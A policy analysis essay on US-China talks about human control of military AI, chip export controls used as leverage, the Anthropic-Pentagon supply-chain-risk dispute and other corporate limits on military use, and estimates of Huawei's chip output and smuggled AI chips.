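Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone choosing a single target would be covered by the first version but might not be covered by the second.

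The Chinese account was more general than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Bessent's words alongside a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua didn't say that Trump accepted this proposal, and its report doesn't single out military uses. Trump was vaguer still, saying that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

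VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the military understanding. The two leaders did issue a joint declaration with Russia's President Putin that day, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. The last repeats that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises talks on nuclear risks. The declaration doesn't mention AI, although Washington and Beijing had already agreed on wording about AI and nuclear weapons in Lima.

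| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Joint text on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI; a constructive exchange on risk | Protest against restrictions on China | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | None, but the separate accounts match |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | A dialogue and an incident channel | None, but the separate accounts largely match |
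| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | Cooperation on AI; AI to stay under human control | None |

The Lima commitment is therefore firmer than the one from Shenzhen, although it covers much less. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the newer understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to settle which actions count as major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is really involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the limits were clear.

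### Did the restrictions make a difference?

Washington released its remote-access rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, saying the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

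The meeting went ahead anyway and was friendly. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese readout promised closer cooperation on AI and drug control. The parts of the readout it cites don't mention chips directly, but the article interprets Xi's remark about managing disagreements constructively as a veiled reference to the new restrictions.

The rule can't have caused positions that China already held. Xi had called for human control of AI in September, and China had accepted the nuclear version two years earlier. The November talks on AI were also scheduled before the rule came out. China complained and then accepted human control of military AI within three days, but this sequence doesn't show that it gave way to pressure.

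The rule was also probably not designed to influence the summit. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed it to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned the week before, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told Global Times that domestic pressure and rivalry between departments had driven it. If they are right, the timing had little to do with how the AI talks were going, so the Chinese reaction is slightly better evidence of what a new restriction does. However, the same controversy could have affected the summit in other ways.

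Better evidence would look different for each explanation:

- If restrictions help, China should offer a limit it had previously refused and ask for chips in return. Both governments' records of the negotiation, or later accounts by Chinese officials, could confirm the link.
- If they hurt, China should postpone the AI talks or withhold information about incidents, and give chip controls as the reason. It has done this over other disputes. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.
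- If they make no difference, the talks should go on at much the same pace, with much the same content, whether Washington tightens its controls or loosens them.

The record so far fits the last explanation best. The Lima statement came while Washington was tightening its controls. The incident channel came eight months after it had relaxed them for some chips, and the Shenzhen understanding came just after it had tightened them again. All three commitments were modest. Three cases are a small sample, and a lot else changed over those two years, including the US president.

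It is also a weak test of the leverage argument, which concerns limits that China would be reluctant to accept, such as a cap on the size of training runs or inspectors in its data centres. China could agree to everything on the list above without giving up a capability it wanted, so it didn't need pressure to agree. There is no public record of Washington offering to lift chip restrictions in return for a limit of this kind, the bargain Aschenbrenner and Amodei had in mind. The opposing argument is also largely untested. Chip restrictions haven't prevented agreements that require little sacrifice, but they could still make China refuse inspections if it suspected that the inspectors were really there to find new targets for export controls.

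### What chip licences bought instead

The United States has used its chip restrictions as a bargaining tool, but mostly for things other than an agreement on AI. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and sales stopped. That month Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements, metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and many other machines.

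Within weeks some carmakers outside China had to stop production because they couldn't get magnets. The two governments cut their tariffs in May but soon accused each other of breaking the deal, and the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China. In London in June they agreed that China would speed up rare-earth export licences and the United States would lift the software restrictions and some others.

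In July Nvidia announced that it would get licences to sell the H20. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the chip was part of the deal over magnets. Bessent had told senators in June that the United States was not exchanging chips for rare earths, but he now said it had used the H20 in the negotiations. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

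The same pattern repeated in September 2025, when Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, which applied even to some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up only 0.1% of the value. It singled out uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential. The rule worked in much the same way as the American "long-arm jurisdiction" that China had objected to for years. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff. When he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, they agreed to suspend the blacklist extension and the new rare-earth controls for a year.

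Trump then told Xi in December that the United States would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20 by BIS's measure. According to Mondaq (2026), the licensing rule that followed in January also protected American buyers. It kept exports to China below half of the computing power that the seller shipped to American customers, and sellers had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders. The chips had to be tested in the United States, which made them subject to a new 25% import tariff and gave the US government a share of the price. None of these terms required China to limit its AI, and by November Bessent was complaining that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the chips.

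Supporters of the leverage argument can fairly say that Washington used its bargaining power to get magnets and revenue rather than an AI agreement. A supporter of trade with China could answer that these deals made future offers more believable by showing that Washington will relax controls when it gets something in return. But the deals may also have convinced Beijing that it can get chips by restricting minerals, which is probably easier for it than accepting limits on AI.

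China can retaliate with export controls of its own because it dominates several supply chains. The Straits Times cites US government estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite in 2025. The newspaper credits China's export controls with helping to make Washington back down in that year's trade war.

China has also kept its export control system in place. On 24 November 2026, a week after threatening countermeasures, it extended its suspension of the minerals ban by only two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirements remain, as does the ban on supplying American military users. Short extensions let China reconsider after each American move. This one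 may be a sign of goodwill, as the Chinese researcher Zhou Mi says in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), but it also lets China resume the ban in January.

### Before the Miami summit

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' site based on other press reports, lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan among the expected subjects. China's pause on its wider rare-earth controls expires on 10 January 2027, along with other parts of the trade truce.

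Both governments had announced new measures they could bargain with. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. Five days later China said it would require export licences for certain walking and wheeled-leg robots and their main components from 29 December. The German article cites a Reuters report that restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products would follow. It isn't clear whether these are the countermeasures China had threatened over remote access to chips.

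Because so much trade business is unfinished, the leaders could easily trade chip licences for lower tariffs or another rare-earth extension. If they wrote down the Shenzhen understanding, defined a "major" military action and set a threshold for reporting AI incidents, they would have a more substantial AI agreement than any of their earlier meetings produced. But this would support the argument that chip restrictions give leverage only if, in exchange for chips, China accepted a limit it had resisted.

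## Can a firm set norms by controlling access to its services?

A company that runs an AI model or a satellite network on its own equipment can set conditions for customers worldwide without asking any government. Several technology companies have refused certain services to armed forces in this way. These refusals have sometimes changed what an individual customer does, but no government has yet accepted a company's limit as a general rule for its own forces. The company's power also depends on its own government, which can take control of access, as the US government did in June 2026.

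### What a company can require

The basic tool is a usage policy, a list of things customers agree not to do with the service. A policy alone relies on customers to keep that agreement, so a firm may add technical protections. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two that Anthropic uses alongside its policy in the ordinary commercial version of its model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values more reliably, and it runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene.

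Companies also refuse customers from whole countries. OpenAI began blocking access to its developer services from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries. BIS was already looking at the ownership of chip buyers, so Anthropic was probably following the government.

Identity checks let a company sell a dangerous capability to some customers and withhold it from others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners a preview of Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra restrictions, and the closely related Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Releasing a model to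 a few vetted users before a wider public is called staged release.

Vetted access can be very valuable to those who get it. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), some participants in Anthropic's pilot programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious they were or how many have been fixed. A later version, Mythos 5.2, is now available on Amazon's cloud for US government work, but only to public-sector security teams that pass Anthropic's verification programme.

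A company can suspend an account as a last resort, but it first has to notice the violation. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Customers dislike this, and Anthropic admits that it has a real downside.

### How a private term could spread

Rivals may copy a term because their staff or customers expect it, or leave it out to win business.

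A large buyer can spread a term faster by writing it into its purchasing contracts, because every company that wants the business has to accept it. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every US military contract for AI services include permission for "any lawful use", a term that AI companies did not choose.

A legislature can also write one of a company's terms of use into law. The law would bind even companies that dislike the rule, and it might stay in force after the original company loses its lead. Other governments would then have to adopt the rule too for it to become an international norm, since companies' own conduct doesn't create customary international law.

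### SpaceX and Microsoft

SpaceX began supplying Ukraine with Starlink, its satellite internet service, within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian forces soon relied on it to communicate and control drones. In September 2022 they tried to attack Russia's fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones that used Starlink.

Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Musk's interference had allowed the Russian fleet to keep firing missiles at Ukrainian cities.

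In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to limit the use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never intended the service to be a weapon. Ukraine objected but had no comparable network to switch to. That June the Pentagon announced it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which put at least part of the supply under a government contract.

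SpaceX therefore affected at least one military operation, but it did not establish a rule against using commercial satellites to guide weapons. Its decisions depended heavily on Musk's judgement at the time, and the company was already developing a separate service, Starshield, for military customers.

Microsoft's published terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

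An Israeli official said the decision did not damage the military's capabilities. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft enforced its terms, but Israel didn't promise to stop the surveillance and apparently had another supplier.

Microsoft also relied on journalists to discover the problem. It said it had not looked at the customer's content during its review, out of respect for privacy. A cloud company that promises not to read its customers' files can't easily check how they use its service.

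### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began as a contract negotiation. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, which had a looser usage policy than the commercial version. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those limits were in force.

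In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The two sides explain the disagreement differently:

- Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Dario Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said his exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.
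- The Pentagon said that it could not let a supplier veto lawful operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

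Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

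In the bargaining inequality, Anthropic was the supplier and the Pentagon the recipient. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but added that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon therefore probably depended heavily on Anthropic only while it replaced Claude in systems already in use. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the replacement was nearly done.

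The limits might have had little practical effect on the Pentagon. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human involvement. But accepting the limits from a company after a public argument would have meant giving up some authority, which seems to have mattered more to the Pentagon.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue there defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and noted that the company could not reach, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished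 Anthropic for criticising its views.

The judge also thought the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fears. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos.

The other law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motives. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements.

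The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that on this reading the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike. National Law Review makes a similar point about ordinary software companies, which can cut off customers who don't pay. Congress probably didn't intend a law about sabotage to cover such cutoffs.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United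 States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

Neither side has softened its position. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits in the court record.

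Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But Anthropic has many other customers, and its shares closed 17% above their offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might not have been able to refuse.

### What OpenAI accepted

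OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI (2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

However, the contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow without its two exceptions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that technical control makes up for this. OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud, so they don't run on drones or other devices in the field. It also operates filters that it says will let it check whether anyone crosses its limits.

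Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the contract doesn't secure the protections OpenAI claims. The Intercept (2026) objects that the public has no proof of those protections. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Pentagon already "reflects" the company's principles in law and policy. If the limits only repeat current law and policy, they may weaken when the government changes those rules or its lawyers interpret them more loosely.

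Press reports in February said that Musk's AI company, xAI, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work as well. Its agreement gave the Pentagon another alternative to Claude, which strengthened the Pentagon's position against Anthropic.

The companies' technical control over military customers varied a great deal:

| Service | What the company can see | Whether it can stop a use |
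|---|---|---|
| Starlink in Ukraine | Where terminals are | Yes, by area or by terminal |
| Microsoft's cloud for Unit 8200 | Its own business records, but not the stored files | Yes, by disabling services |
| Claude Gov | Nothing the Pentagon types into it | No, once the Pentagon has the model |
| OpenAI's models at the Pentagon | Some uses, through its filters | Probably, since it runs the filters |

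The Pentagon excluded the company that had no means of intervening during an operation and signed with OpenAI, which had kept some ability to intervene. This suggests that the wording of the contract mattered more to officials than a supplier's technical ability to interfere. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, adding a filter that blocks the task might count too, and the Pentagon could then threaten OpenAI with the same designation.

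### The order of 12 June

During the court cases, a different part of the government took control of access to Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

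The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique that revealed minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

The Pentagon's chief information officer supported the order and said some things mattered more than a company's revenue or stock-market value. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, expected that users would now have to prove their citizenship, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

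The Commerce Department claimed two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown gives several reasons why this was new:

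- The department treated the model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights.
- It treated using a model over a network as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code.
- It relied on rules about military intelligence in particular countries to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

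Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but it has doubts about the legal method. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the requirement altogether. The order lasted 18 days, too short for a court to settle whether it was lawful, so the government could try something similar again.

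Also on 26 June, another American developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step towards wider release. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between companies and the government on such launches, but the developer may not have felt entirely free to refuse after seeing Anthropic's models go offline shortly before.

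### What have companies achieved?

The clearest results are changes to individual contracts and services. Microsoft withdrew a service from one unit, and SpaceX withheld coverage from one attack. Anthropic kept its two limits in force at the Pentagon for about a year, then lost the business. OpenAI says it secured similar limits, but outsiders can't confirm how much they restrict the Pentagon.

Anthropic also changed the public debate, or at least greatly intensified it. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a former CIA director, former security officials and Catholic theologians urged the appeals court to rehear the case. Employees of OpenAI and Google had supported Anthropic in court in March. Anthropic's supporters didn't all have the same reasons. A trade association, for example, may simply not want the Pentagon to be able to blacklist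 its members.

OpenAI now supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is evidence that the two largest independent developers broadly agree on these limits, but not that any government agrees with them. The Pentagon's general rule is still "any lawful use".

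Staged release has come closer to becoming a norm. OpenAI released an early language model in stages in 2019, Anthropic did something similar with Mythos, and by June 2026 the US government was asking another company to do the same. Officials had a working example to copy, though they may have wanted staged release anyway once they saw what the models could do. It also suited them because it kept a dangerous capability away from adversaries and gave American defenders a head start. Anthropic's limits on military use, by contrast, would have restricted the government itself. This limited evidence suggests that governments adopt company practices that help them control others and resist those that restrict their own actions.

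### Should a company have this power?

Critics of Anthropic object that it is unelected and that its chief executive answers mainly to shareholders, whereas military policy belongs to the president and Congress, who answer to voters. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Thayer (2026) argues the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks that a supplier the military relies on creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

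The reply is that Anthropic declined to sell something, which is different from deciding what the military does. In March the California court noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could find a supplier willing to allow all lawful uses (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). The civil liberties group FIRE (2026) and its allies add that the US Constitution protects a company's choices about how to design its model, including its safeguards. Anthropic may also know better than a general when Claude is likely to make mistakes, but this argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic was partly objecting to what the law allows.

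This reply is convincing when a company announces general limits in advance and the customer has other options. It is much weaker for SpaceX, which made a decision about a particular attack when Ukraine had no other network to use.

The argument that the Pentagon can turn to a competitor would also become weaker if Anthropic's limits spread. If every leading developer refused to let its models control autonomous weapons, the companies would in effect be setting military policy. A company that wants its limit to become a norm therefore can't defend it for long by pointing to its competitors. It needs a legislature to adopt the limit, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they want laws on at least some of these questions. Anthropic objected to the June order partly because it believes the government should have the power to block unsafe models, but under a fair procedure set out in statute.

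Even under an American law, foreign customers would have no vote. Ukraine could only try to persuade SpaceX, and a German company using Fable 5 lost access because of a letter from Washington about a danger the company had probably never heard of. A foreign government that builds its services on an American model has to trust both the company's terms and the US government's restraint, which gives it a reason to look for an alternative.

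## How quickly does using the lever weaken it?

A government that fears losing American supply still has very few alternatives for AI chips, and American companies own a growing share of the world's AI compute. Models are easier to replace, because a customer who loses access to the best ones can usually download one that is only a few months behind.

### Who supplied what in 2026

Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These shares are measured in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does half the work of Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100.

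| Stage | Who holds it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | American firms, with Nvidia alone above 60% | 2026 |
| Advanced fabrication | Taiwan's TSMC, for almost every leading AI chip | 2026 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | The Dutch firm ASML, for every machine on sale | 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korean firms, roughly 80%; Micron of the United States, most of the rest | Mid-2025 |
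| Compute added since 2022, by location | United States 72%, China about 10% | October 2026 |

The figures in the last row come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. They leave about 18% for all other countries combined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by owner, excludes smuggled chips, and puts Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025. An older Epoch AI count gave China 15% of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025. These measures are too different to show how fast China's share has changed.

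Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Rapid growth in computing power also makes it harder for a country to rely on chips it bought before its supply stopped. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months as of October 2026. At that rate, the chips sold in one quarter provide about six times as much computing power as those sold in the same quarter two years earlier. The country's existing chips soon make up a small part of the world's computing power.

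### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia.

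Even 4% overstates what China could do alone. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which limits the work they do well. The rest use foreign memory that Chinese firms smuggled in or stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024. The stockpile held more than 10 million units, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of it in 2026. Buyers who expect a control will hoard, and hoarding gained Huawei about two years.

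Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could produce using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei would, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so its total computing power would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory, because Chinese factories are expanding, but its newer chips should do 9 times as much computing per gigabyte as Huawei's, so its total would still be about 100 times as large. Even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028.

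*Escape Velocity*, a forecast by the consultancy Futurum, is much more confident about China. It expects Chinese firms to stop depending on foreign suppliers for advanced memory by 2028 and for AI chips in 2027 or 2028. Its evidence is Huawei's revenue from AI chips, which grew almost fourteenfold between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025. But revenue doesn't show who made the parts, and a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found TSMC processors and South Korean memory. Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing because it counts the parts Huawei can get.

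It is hard to say how much American controls have accelerated China's chip industry. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, so it would have built an industry anyway. The controls may have done more for Huawei's software, which is far less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it had to go back to Nvidia even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to find the faults in Huawei's software, and fixing them improves it for the next user. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make the software competitive, though the process has barely started.

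### Why did China take so few H200s?

The small number of H200s reaching China might suggest that Chinese companies no longer need Nvidia. It mostly reflects a decision by their government.

Beijing had already blocked the weaker H20. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that about 700,000 of those chips sat idle in 2025 after officials, citing security, told companies to stop buying them. In January 2026 Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). But by May the ten companies with American permission to buy had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, and Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to a report relayed in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's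 coveted H200*.

In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* adds that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason and had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to 25 October.

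The companies still want Nvidia's products. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over 3 million weaker Nvidia cards that comply with the export rules, with a combined list price of more than $35 billion. A worldwide memory shortage may explain part of the price rise, but buyers would be unlikely to pay so much if Huawei's chips were nearly as good.

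In the bargaining inequality, dependence is high for the Chinese companies but lower for their government, which also cares about Huawei's sales and the risk of a later cut-off. Washington made matters worse by requiring the chips to pass through the United States, which Engadget reports made Chinese officials worry about hidden vulnerabilities.

According to CNA, Beijing wanted companies to use a limited number of H200s for training models and to prefer Chinese chips for running them. This lets China buy American chips where its own are weakest while reserving most of the market for Huawei.

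### Counting smuggled chips

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold. Journalists' reports suggested between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 75 sellers with about 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 chips.

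Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines a version of this method with a count from the export side. Indictments and news investigations describe missing or diverted chips worth nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about half of them in one case involving employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI lowers this figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, though the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80%. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other, and it draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

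The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI compute and three-quarters of what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

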